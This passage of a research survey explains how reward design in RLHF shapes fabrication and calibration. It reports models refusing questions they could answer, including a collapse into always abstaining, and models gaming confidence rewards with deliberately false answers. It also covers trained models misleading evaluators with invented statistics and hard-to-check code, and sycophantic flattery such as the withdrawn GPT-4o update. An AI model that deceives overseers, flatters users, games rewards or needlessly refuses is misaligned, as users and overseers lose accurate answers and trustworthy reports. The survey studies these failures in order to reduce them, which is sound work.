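But this rule doesn't reward honest probabilities. The adjusted reward is linear in s, so a model does best by claiming 100% whenever its expected score is above average and 0% whenever it is below. The simple payment rule for raters had the same flaw. On TruthfulQA, PPO-C lowered confidence overall, but the remaining differences in confidence didn't help identify wrong answers. It did better on some other sets, with an AUC of 0.60 on professional knowledge when the model reasoned first.

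Both repairs also depend on the raters' judgements used to train the reward model. If raters chose the description of Storyhouse over the admission that no such shop was found, PPO-M would teach the reward model to prefer that description when it is stated with high confidence.

### Training that made errors harder to catch

Training may also change a model's arguments, making its mistakes harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge answers from models before and after RLHF.

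One task used QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it in two separate runs, one using a reward model they had trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other using a reward model they had trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. Then 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them, to decide which answer was right.

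The other task was programming. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test inputs. During training, the model received a reward when its program passed two easy tests. The researchers chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. The reward resembled human judgement fairly well, since evaluators' verdicts correlated more strongly with the two easy tests (0.59) than with true correctness (0.49).

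RLHF raised the evaluators' approval in all three settings but barely changed how often the model was right. The next table shows the rise in approval and, for questions that both versions of the model got wrong, the share of answers that evaluators approved.

| Setting | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward from judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
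| QuALITY, reward from general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

When the reward came from judgements of arguments, the share of wrong answers that evaluators didn't approve fell from 59% to 35%. This share is roughly the detection rate, but it also includes cases where the evaluator was unsure. Evaluators also became more confident in their mistakes, and on QuALITY they more often approved wrong answers with 100% confidence.

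Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after RLHF, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the change. Lack of effort can't explain it either, because evaluators used the full three minutes on QuALITY before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

The trained model's arguments fit the prediction that convincing fabrications survive preference training. Both versions invented evidence, but the untrained model's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one case, the trained model defended a wrong answer about the funding of open-access journals with made-up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. It also quoted real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, so checking that the quotations were genuine would not have exposed the error.

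On one programming problem, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3%, and its clear structure made the error easy to find. The trained model tended to write denser code, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests.

Wen and colleagues then repeated the training with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy rose, and false approvals increased much less than with the flawed rewards. On QuALITY, this reward did not depend on the explanation, which was often unconvincing, and many evaluators chose "not sure". This is evidence that flawed rewards caused the extra false approvals, although these evaluations covered only 160 of the original 250 questions.

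The researchers also tried to detect such errors with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe did little better than guessing on the model they had trained, though it worked well on one that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### The failed replication

These results may greatly overstate what ordinary RLHF does. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the reward models for QuALITY were given only the question, the two answers and the argument. Without the story, they could not check whether the argument was true.

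The model in training didn't see enough of the story either. The software cut each story off after about 480 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. Without that information, a model can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

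They then fixed the setting that used general preferences by giving the full story to both the model and the reward model, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and having the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

The replication covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so we don't know how often people would approve the repaired model's remaining errors. Those errors could still be more convincing than the ones it made before training.

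One of Chandna and colleagues' control experiments also weakens their explanation. They withheld the story from the reward model and shortened it for the model in training, as in the original experiment, but kept the newer model and the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text clearly prevented the model from improving, but contrary to their claim, it can't be the whole reason for the original pattern. The change of model or of instructions must have mattered as well.

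They raise a milder objection to the programming result. The software cut off about a third of the task descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They did not fix these problems and rerun the training. The objection about the missing story doesn't apply to this result, because the reward came from running the programs.

The original researchers replied that the flawed reward models were part of the design, since people with little time can't check a long article either. They said they had never instructed or trained the model to deceive anyone. They also argued that popular training software commonly cuts texts short, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still have to cut them.

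This is a fair defence of an experiment on weak supervision, but Wen and colleagues had presented their method as a standard RLHF pipeline and had not mentioned that the reward models were not given the story. Developers who can give a reward model the relevant text would normally do it, so the size of the effect on QuALITY is a poor guide to what they should expect.

The critique gives no reason to doubt the human measurements, which found that evaluators approved more wrong answers from these trained models. The experiment still shows what can happen when the reward can't depend on the truth. In the formula, a reward model that isn't given the story has a very low detection rate for any coherent argument, so the bonus for sounding convincing determines the score.

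For questions like the one about Storyhouse, the flawed experiment may be closer to real training than the repaired one, because the reward model has no document to check Margaret Lau's survey against and most raters wouldn't look for one. The repaired experiment is a better guide to training on questions about a supplied text.

### Agreeing with the user

A model can also win approval by telling users what they want to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people and reward models sometimes prefer a convincing answer that endorses a user's mistake to one that corrects it. Much like confidence, agreement raises an answer's score and makes its errors harder to notice, because a user who already believes a claim has little reason to check it.

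Wen and colleagues point out that the human part of that study used answers from a model explicitly instructed to deceive. It therefore shows that people can fall for such answers, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users, which they distinguish from feedback from paid annotators.

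In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, excessively flattering and agreeable. According to OpenAI, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

OpenAI made several changes in the same update, so the case can't show how much of the problem came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It is also only indirect evidence about fabrication, because a model can flatter people without inventing anything. But both problems can arise when the reward depends on a user's first reaction. A developer could give paid raters sources and time to check answers, but it can't do that for users.

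## Rewards that make admitting doubt worthwhile

Even if a developer knows for certain whether each of a model's answers is right, training can encourage fabrication, depending on the reward the model gets for declining to answer.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this to an exam that doesn't penalize mistakes. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is the better choice whenever p is above zero.

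The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. On a test graded only right or wrong, these guesses would have scored no worse than "I don't know", and even a random date has about one chance in 365 of earning the point.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on them, gets 4 right and scores 64, so it ranks higher despite giving 36 false answers. Kalai and his co-authors reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

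*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal between two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini had a slightly higher share of right answers than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

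OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* acknowledges that tests don't directly cause hallucinations. It argues that the incentive to guess still affects what developers release, because they use test scores to choose training data, designs and models. GPT-5-mini shows that a developer can resist this pressure and lose only a little accuracy. But the incentive acts directly on a model when developers use right-or-wrong grading as the training reward.

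### Where the wrong guesses come from

The grading rule explains why a model guesses when it is unsure, but not where so many plausible false answers come from. Kalai and colleagues trace them to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They prove that a model will make errors after this stage even if the text contains none.

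The proof uses the model as a classifier. Take a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones, and count a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that sorts these statements badly must be giving some false ones a high probability, which means it will also write them. The result is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers / possible errors) − calibration gap

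The calibration gap is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the total probability of those statements in the training text. Pretraining tends to make this gap small. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the middle term is only 2/364, or about 0.5%.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer a birthday it hasn't learned. For arbitrary facts like these, the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

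This account explains invented references less well. Publications usually appear in many places, so the bound predicts few errors, yet models are known for inventing references. The theorem gives only a minimum error rate, so this doesn't contradict it, and the researchers suggest that neural networks may store titles less reliably than a database does. Later training can reduce all these errors, but a reward that only marks answers right or wrong doesn't favor "I don't know" over a doubtful answer.

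### Charging for wrong answers

The remedy is an old one from school exams. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive when p is greater than t and negative when p is smaller, so answering is worthwhile only above the threshold. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.)

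The table gives the expected score from answering. Abstaining always earns 0.

| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Giving t points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. With t at 0.75, the model gets 0.75 points for "I don't know" and should answer only if its expected score from answering is higher.

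No single threshold suits every question, because a made-up weight limit for a lift does more harm than a made-up expansion of an acronym. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A model could then guess when mistakes carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, and evaluators could test whether it adjusts. They concede that real users rarely state a threshold, and that scoring only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions does not account for hedged replies such as "I would guess".

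### Wrong answers and abstentions in developers' models

The same researchers tested 2025 models from four developers on SimpleQA, first without mentioning any scoring rule. They published each model's score with no penalty, which is its share of right answers, and its score with a penalty of 1, which is that share minus the share of wrong answers. The difference between the two scores is the share of wrong answers, and the remaining responses are abstentions. The published scores are rounded, so the figures below could be off by about a point.

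| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37% | 30% | 33% |

Claude gave the fewest right answers but made about as many errors as Gemini, because it abstained on a third of the questions. When the researchers told it that abstaining would earn nothing, its share of right answers rose to 46%. If its other answers stayed the same, it got about a quarter of the questions it had skipped right (9 of 33 percentage points), so abstaining on them made sense under any penalty for a wrong answer above about 0.4.

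Stating a penalty of 1 raised all four models' scores, by 0.03 points per question for Gemini and 0.20 for Grok. But the models didn't adjust enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had abstained on every question.

The researchers also tried a simple consistency check. The model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that the answers disagreed. Without a stated rule, the check reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14%, but it also reduced right answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Under open rubrics, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty. When there was no penalty, the researchers adapted it to pick the better of the two answers. The comparison used default settings and did not equalize costs, so it is a poor basis for ranking the four developers.

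### Rewarding honest confidence

A threshold rewards the model for choosing correctly between an answer and silence, but the user still can't tell a 76% answer from a 99% one. The alternative is to have the model state a probability with every answer. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the model's stated confidence. The reward is

reward = y − (q − y)²

The squared gap is the Brier score, named after a meteorologist who used it to grade weather forecasts, and it also underlies the payment rule for honest raters. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one loses q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

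p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

As with the raters' payments, a model scores highest on average by reporting its confidence honestly. If it has a 0.6 chance of being right, it scores an average of 0.36 points by stating 0.6, but only 0.20 by stating 1.0. This avoids the flaw in Leng and colleagues' repair, PPO-C, which rewarded models for stating 0% or 100%.

With honest reporting, the expected reward is p², so the model earns more by finding a better answer. Its expected reward for answering is never below the 0 points it would get for silence. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average if the model labels it 10%. This reward encourages honest confidence, but it would still encourage the model to produce a date for an unknown birthday, so the developer would need software that withholds answers below some confidence level.

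The two remedies are closely related. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derive the Brier-type reward from the threshold rule. Suppose the threshold t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and software shows the answer only if q is at least t. A right answer that the software shows earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and withholding the answer earns t. Averaged over all thresholds, the reward is

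q × y + (1 − q²)/2

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives 2qy − q², which equals y − (q − y)² because y is either 0 or 1. Training with the Brier-type reward therefore prepares the model for every threshold, so the developer can choose one later.

### Confidence rewards that a model can exploit

The correctness term in this reward is essential. If the reward were only −(q − y)², a model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.24 points on average by giving its best answer and stating 60% confidence. It would lose nothing by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

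In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards prevent it. Such a reward must rise with stated confidence when the answer is right and fall with it when the answer is wrong. The expected reward must be highest when the model reports its confidence honestly, and an honest model's expected reward must rise with its chance of being right.

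The balance between the two parts matters too. If the developer multiplies the squared gap by a weight k, an honest model expects

p − k × p × (1 − p)

When the weight k is at most 1, the expected reward rises steadily with p, the chance of being right. When k = 2, a model with a 30% chance of being right averages −0.12 points if it gives its best answer and 0 if it gives a deliberately false one with 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues therefore classify the Brier-type reward as safe only for weights up to 1.

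A larger weight can make "I don't know" a better choice than an unsure answer. With k = 4, for example, answering honestly has a positive expected reward only when p is above 0.75, just as with a penalty of 3. But a deliberate falsehood labelled with 0% confidence earns as much as "I don't know", so the model has no incentive to admit doubt rather than fabricate.

Replacing the squared gap with a logarithmic penalty is unsafe at any weight, because it outweighs the correctness point when the chance of being right is small enough. With a small weight, this happens only for answers that are almost certainly wrong.

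Tan and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. They report that models selectively exploited the unsafe rewards on ordinary datasets, while the safe rewards resisted this.

Safe rewards can also differ in which mistakes they penalize more. One reward in their study gives q points for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If the true chance is 70%, stating 90% earns about 0.13 points less than stating 70%, while stating 50% earns about 0.05 less. With the Brier-type reward, the difference is 0.04 in both cases. In their experiments, rewards that penalized overconfidence more tended to produce less confident models, as intended. A developer who worries mainly about assertive fabrications could reasonably accept some underconfidence in exchange.

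### Training with a fixed penalty

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with the simplest version of the threshold rule: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of answers to each question, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

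If a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, a right-or-wrong reward scores them all the same, so the model learns nothing from that group. The three-way reward scores the abstentions higher, which makes them more likely. When a group also contains a right answer, that answer scores highest. Accordingly, during training the model abstained more often in groups without a right answer and less often in groups with one.

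The researchers tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions and gave it retrieved documents that might contain the answer. The table shows averages over the four sets. R-Tuning, an earlier method, trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong in all 256 attempts.

| Training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
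| RLHF | 42.9% | 49.6% | 7.5% |
| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The right-or-wrong reward produced the most right answers and almost eliminated abstention, as the theory predicts. Compared with that reward, TruthRL reduced wrong answers by 29 percentage points and right answers by 8. If the two models would otherwise have given the same answers, only about a fifth of the answers TruthRL withheld would have been right. At a 50% threshold, withholding them was better on average than giving them.

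The loss was greater on the hardest set, MuSiQue, where questions require several steps of reasoning. TruthRL answered 15.0% of these questions correctly and 15.9% incorrectly, compared with 26.1% and 73.7% for the right-or-wrong reward. A researcher who can check every answer might prefer the less truthful model, since it gets more questions right. For someone who can't check, having fewer wrong answers probably matters more.

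The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, and in tests without retrieved documents. Without documents, R-Tuning made Qwen decline so many questions that it answered only 9.8% correctly and 11.3% wrongly. TruthRL led to a similar share of wrong answers (12.9%) but nearly twice as many right ones (18.6%).

### Training on stated confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models with the Brier-type reward, a method they call RLCR. The model reasons about a question, answers it and then states its confidence. They conclude that RLCR models were at least as accurate as models given ordinary training, and that their confidence was much better calibrated, including on kinds of question the training had not covered.

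But calibration errors on unfamiliar tasks often remained high, and the trained models sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. If a model gives 80% confidence to each of two birthdays for the same person, at least one of those figures must be much too high. The reward scores each answer separately, so it doesn't check for such contradictions.

Wu and colleagues at ByteDance applied the same idea to Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, using mathematics problems. They measured the benefit of abstention by comparing the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds, with the ratio when the model answered everything. On BeyondAIME, a set of difficult competition problems, the logarithm of the improvement was 0.806 for their model and 0.207 for GPT-5. If these are natural logarithms, abstention multiplied the ratio by about 2.2 for their model and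 1.2 for GPT-5.

The measure compares each model with itself, so this result doesn't mean the small model is more reliable than GPT-5. A model that makes more errors can also improve more by withholding them. The result does show that training can teach a small model to recognize many of its own errors, at least in the subject it was trained on.

The researchers then tested the model on SimpleQA without training it on factual questions. Its calibration error was similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. This is encouraging evidence that calibration transfers to new kinds of questions, but a low calibration error is easier to achieve on questions a model mostly gets wrong. A model that was right 5% of the time and always stated 5% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help users tell which answers to trust.

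Wu and colleagues also found a source of confidence scores that takes less compute. PPO, the algorithm used for RLHF in earlier experiments, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. When the reward depends on correctness, the critic's prediction estimates the chance that the answer is right. This estimate was highly competitive with stated confidence.

### Putting the threshold in the request

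A model that could follow a threshold stated in the request would need no extra software to withhold its answers. Wu and colleagues tried to train this ability by picking a random threshold for each question, stating it in the request and applying the matching penalty. But the model refused about equally often whatever the threshold, and it refused too much even when mistakes carried no penalty.

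In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026), also at ByteDance, traced the failure to a step in GRPO. After subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward, the algorithm divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose a group contains four wrong answers and four abstentions. With a penalty of 1, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the wrong answers end up at −1 and the abstentions at +1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the results are the same. The model can't learn that mistakes are penalized more heavily in the second case.

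Only groups that contain a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention preserve information about the size of the penalty, and such groups were rare. He and colleagues removed the division, but then the penalties at high thresholds became so large that a few questions could dominate training. They gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds during training, until a right answer earned 1 − t and a wrong one lost t. This scaling doesn't change when answering is worthwhile, because it multiplies all the rewards for a question by the same positive number.

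Their method, RLEC, succeeded where the earlier attempt had failed. They trained Qwen3-4B on 30,000 questions, half of them mathematics problems and half from a modified version of HotpotQA, and tested it on eight question sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Threshold in the request | Questions not answered | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 19% | about 68% |
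| 90% | about 49% | about 81% |

TruthRL and the method that Wu and colleagues had tried barely responded to the threshold. RLEC did respond, but not enough. When a user asks for answers that are at least 90% likely to be right, about 19 in 100 are wrong, almost twice the 10 that the threshold allows. Users can therefore raise the threshold to make RLEC more cautious, but they can't rely on it to deliver the accuracy they ask for.

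### Collapse into silence

A penalty for wrong answers can also train a model to refuse everything. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this happens. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and a refusal scores 0, and a model has a 30% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 90% chance on each of another 40. Answering all 100 would score 60 × (−1.8) + 40 × 0.6 = −84 points on average, which is worse than refusing them all. The best policy is to answer only the 40 easier questions, for an average of 24 points.

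Early in training, the model may not distinguish well between the two kinds of question. Its score then rises as it answers fewer questions of either kind, from −84 when it answers all of them to −42 when it answers a random half, and towards 0 when it answers almost none. To a developer, the rising reward would look like progress.

In principle, further training should teach the model to answer the easier questions again. But a model learns about answering only when it answers. In the analysis, the learning signal is proportional to

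(chance of answering) × (1 − chance of answering)

This is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. RLHF's usual penalty for drifting from the original model should pull the model back, but Che and colleagues show that this pull shrinks by the same factor, so it is weakest when correction is most needed.

The advantage calculation in GRPO can override the penalty a developer sets for wrong answers. When a model that declines almost every question gives one answer in a group of eight, dividing by the standard deviation turns any penalty for a wrong answer into about −2.6 and any reward for a right answer into about +2.6. The penalty and reward are then equal in size, so training favors answering whenever the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. If the developer intended a penalty 4.5 times the reward, that threshold should be 82%,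 so training would encourage the model to answer questions it should decline, where its chance of being right is between 50% and 82%.

In the analysis, a model collapses only if answering everything loses points on average, its tendency to answer one question is tied to its tendency to answer others, and it can abstain during training. The proofs cover simplified models, and the researchers say the proofs do not apply to ordinary language models. They did observe the collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which within ten training steps stopped answering questions it could still solve. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed but later recovered.

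TruthRL did not collapse, so the risk of collapse depends on the questions and the training set-up. Its penalty is 1, so the distortion in GRPO wouldn't have changed its threshold anyway.

Che and colleagues recommend removing abstention from training. The model has to answer every question and state its confidence, the reward combines correctness with the Brier score, and software withholds doubtful answers only after training. The model keeps receiving feedback on every question, so it can't learn to stop answering. In their tests, this raised accuracy, calibration and the share of questions answered. However, the model still composes false answers, and a product that shows them without the confidence figure would give users no protection.

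### Refusing questions the model can answer

Even without a collapse, a model may decline questions that it could answer correctly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in *CalibraRL* by sampling more answers from Llama 3 to questions it had declined. When the model did answer, it was usually wrong on many of these questions, but it was right more than half the time on some and nearly always on a few.

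A fixed reward of 0 treats all these abstentions alike. CalibraRL instead bases the reward for abstaining on the other answers in the group. If the model abstains once and answers wrongly in its three other attempts, the estimated probability that its true accuracy is below one half is 94%, and the abstention earns about 0.44 points. If the three other attempts are right, the abstention loses 0.44 points.

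The method also deducts more for confident errors, but it measures confidence by the average probability of the words in the answer instead of asking the model. A wrong answer loses about 1.4 points at 90% confidence and 1.05 at 30%. Because a wrong answer always loses at least 1 point, the model can't gain points by making a deliberate mistake. Across two models and three sets of questions, the calibration error fell by an average of 30.8%.

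CalibraRL needs some attempted answers to work. If every response in a group is an abstention, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore could not help a model that had already collapsed into always abstaining.

### From short answers to invented details

These experiments mostly used questions with one short answer that software could check against a key, so they avoided human errors in labelling answers as correct and rewards for long answers. A reply about Storyhouse might contain ten claims, and the user couldn't tell from a single figure of 60% for the whole reply whether to doubt the shop, the survey or the journal.

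Wu and colleagues trained a model to give a confidence for each step of an answer, so that a display could highlight doubtful steps. Nobody had marked the individual steps, so the model learned their reliability only from whether the final answer was right. On BeyondAIME, the logarithm of the improvement was 0.183 for their model and 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, or about 20% and 2% if the logarithms are natural.

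This works in mathematics because a wrong step usually makes the result wrong. An invented survey can appear in an otherwise accurate answer without affecting any other claim, so training a model to express doubt about it would probably require grading each detail separately.

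## When the verdict of "correct" comes from a fallible rater

Rewarding a model for admitting doubt requires knowing which answers are right, and the proofs by Tan and colleagues assume that each question has a well-defined set of correct answers. In a long answer, a person or a program has to judge which claims are correct, and both make mistakes.

### A penalty that applies only to errors raters catch

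The following calculation extends the scoring rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues and does not come from a published study. If the rater marks an answer right, the model earns 1 point. If the rater marks it wrong, the model loses λ points, and "I don't know" earns 0. Suppose the answer has probability p of being right, raters catch a wrong answer with probability d, and they never mark a right answer wrong. The average score for answering is

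1 − (1 − p) × d × (1 + λ)

so answering beats abstaining when

p > 1 − 1 / [d × (1 + λ)]

If raters catch every error, a penalty of 1 gives the usual threshold of one half. If they catch half of the errors or fewer, the same penalty gives a threshold of zero or below, and the model gains by answering every question, even when its best guess is very poor.

If raters detect a share d of errors, the developer needs a penalty of 2/d − 1 to restore a threshold of one half. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment on tone, the ratio of reported to true errors was about 57% for cautious answers, 21% for answers without an instruction and 9% for authoritative ones. If these were detection rates, the penalties would have to be about 2.5, 8.4 and 21. The table uses the unrounded ratios to show how likely an answer must be to be right before giving it scores better on average than not answering.

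| Penalty | Cautious tone | No instruction | Authoritative tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | always pays | always pays |
| 2.5 | 50% | always pays | always pays |
| 8.4 | 81% | 50% | always pays |
| 21 | 92% | 79% | 49% |

No single penalty gives the same threshold for every tone. At a penalty of 8.4, a model with a 60% chance of being right loses 1.1 points on average by answering cautiously and gains 0.7 by answering authoritatively. At a penalty of 21, it loses 4.0 points with the cautious answer and still gains 0.2 with the authoritative one. The advantage of the authoritative tone grows from 1.8 points to 4.2, so raising the penalty to discourage fabrication also increases the reward for sounding sure.

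The developer could instead set a penalty of 2.5 for cautious answers and 21 for authoritative ones. Both tones would then earn the same average score, so the model would gain nothing by changing its tone. But the developer would need to measure the detection rate for each tone. The model may also learn other ways of hiding errors, such as denser prose or more references, and nobody has measured detection rates for those.

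### When raters also reject right answers

False alarms limit how far the penalty can rise. If raters mark a share f of right answers as wrong, a right answer earns on average

1 − f × (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 21 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, an answer the model is certain is right earns −0.1 points on average, so the model does best by never answering. Hosking and colleagues' raters must have had a lower false-alarm rate for authoritative answers, because they marked only 2.2% of those answers wrong in total. Raters told to be suspicious could easily reach 5%.

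A smaller penalty corrects the average reward but gives the model a weak training signal. If raters catch 9% of wrong answers and reject 5% of right ones, a penalty of about 13 brings the threshold back to one half. Right answers then earn 0.28 points on average, and wrong ones lose 0.28. But each verdict is worth either +1 or −13, so the model has to learn from an average difference of about half a point when individual rewards differ by 14. If raters instead reject 8% of right answers, those answers lose points on average again.

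Now suppose raters have sources and catch 60% of wrong answers, while still wrongly flagging 5% of right ones. A penalty of about 2 gives a threshold of one half, and the average reward is +0.85 for right answers and −0.85 for wrong ones. Changing the penalty can't produce this improvement, because it scales the gap between those averages and the random variation in reward by the same factor. If raters flag right and wrong answers equally often, the penalty only determines whether the model answers everything or nothing.

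Rewards for honest confidence have the same weakness. The Brier-type reward makes it best for a model to state the true probability of the verdict it will receive. If that verdict comes from raters, the probability is

p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × (1 − d)

If an authoritative claim has a 20% chance of being right, and raters catch 9% of false claims and never reject true ones, the chance that they approve it is 93%. A model that gave 93% as its confidence would be well calibrated to the raters' approval but would greatly overstate the chance that the claim is true.

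### Training on checked claims

Better detection therefore requires a better rater. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human rater with two automatic ones. Both first split an answer into separate claims. One used a small language model to compare each claim with Wikipedia, as in *FActScore*. The other used no outside source. It turned each claim into a question, had Llama 1 answer it 20 times, and estimated the chance that the claim was true as the share of attempts that gave the most common answer.

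The researchers sampled ten biographies of each of 296 people for one task, and six answers to each of six questions about 150 medical conditions for the other. In every pair, they labeled the answer with the higher average score as preferred. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO, which needs no separate reward model, and tested it on people and conditions it had not trained on. The table shows the average number of right and wrong claims per answer for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 Chat is Meta's own version, trained on human preferences.

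| Model | Biographies: right | Biographies: wrong | Medical: right | Medical: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before factuality training | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Trained with Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Trained with the model's own consistency | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Training with Wikipedia cut wrong claims in biographies by more than half and added correct ones, so the model did not improve merely by saying less. Since the same kind of checker supplied the reward and the test scores, the model might have learned to exploit the checker's mistakes. The researchers therefore hired people to check Llama 1's answers and gave them the title of the relevant Wikipedia article. They judged 58% of the claims in biographies correct before training and 85% after. For medical answers, the share rose from 66% to 84%.

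Training on consistency takes fewer resources, but the model lost some right claims. It also can't catch a falsehood that the model repeats every time. On medical questions, however, Llama 1 made more right claims after this training, but also slightly more errors, 6.9 per answer instead of 6.3.

Tian and colleagues also noticed that the trained models wrote more direct, objective sentences and fewer casual phrases. For Llama 2, GPT-4 rated the Wikipedia-trained version as less conversational in 21 of 32 comparisons. The study did not score assertiveness, but readers tend to take plain statements as certain, so they may be less likely to doubt the two wrong claims left in each biography.

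### When better answers teach a model to invent

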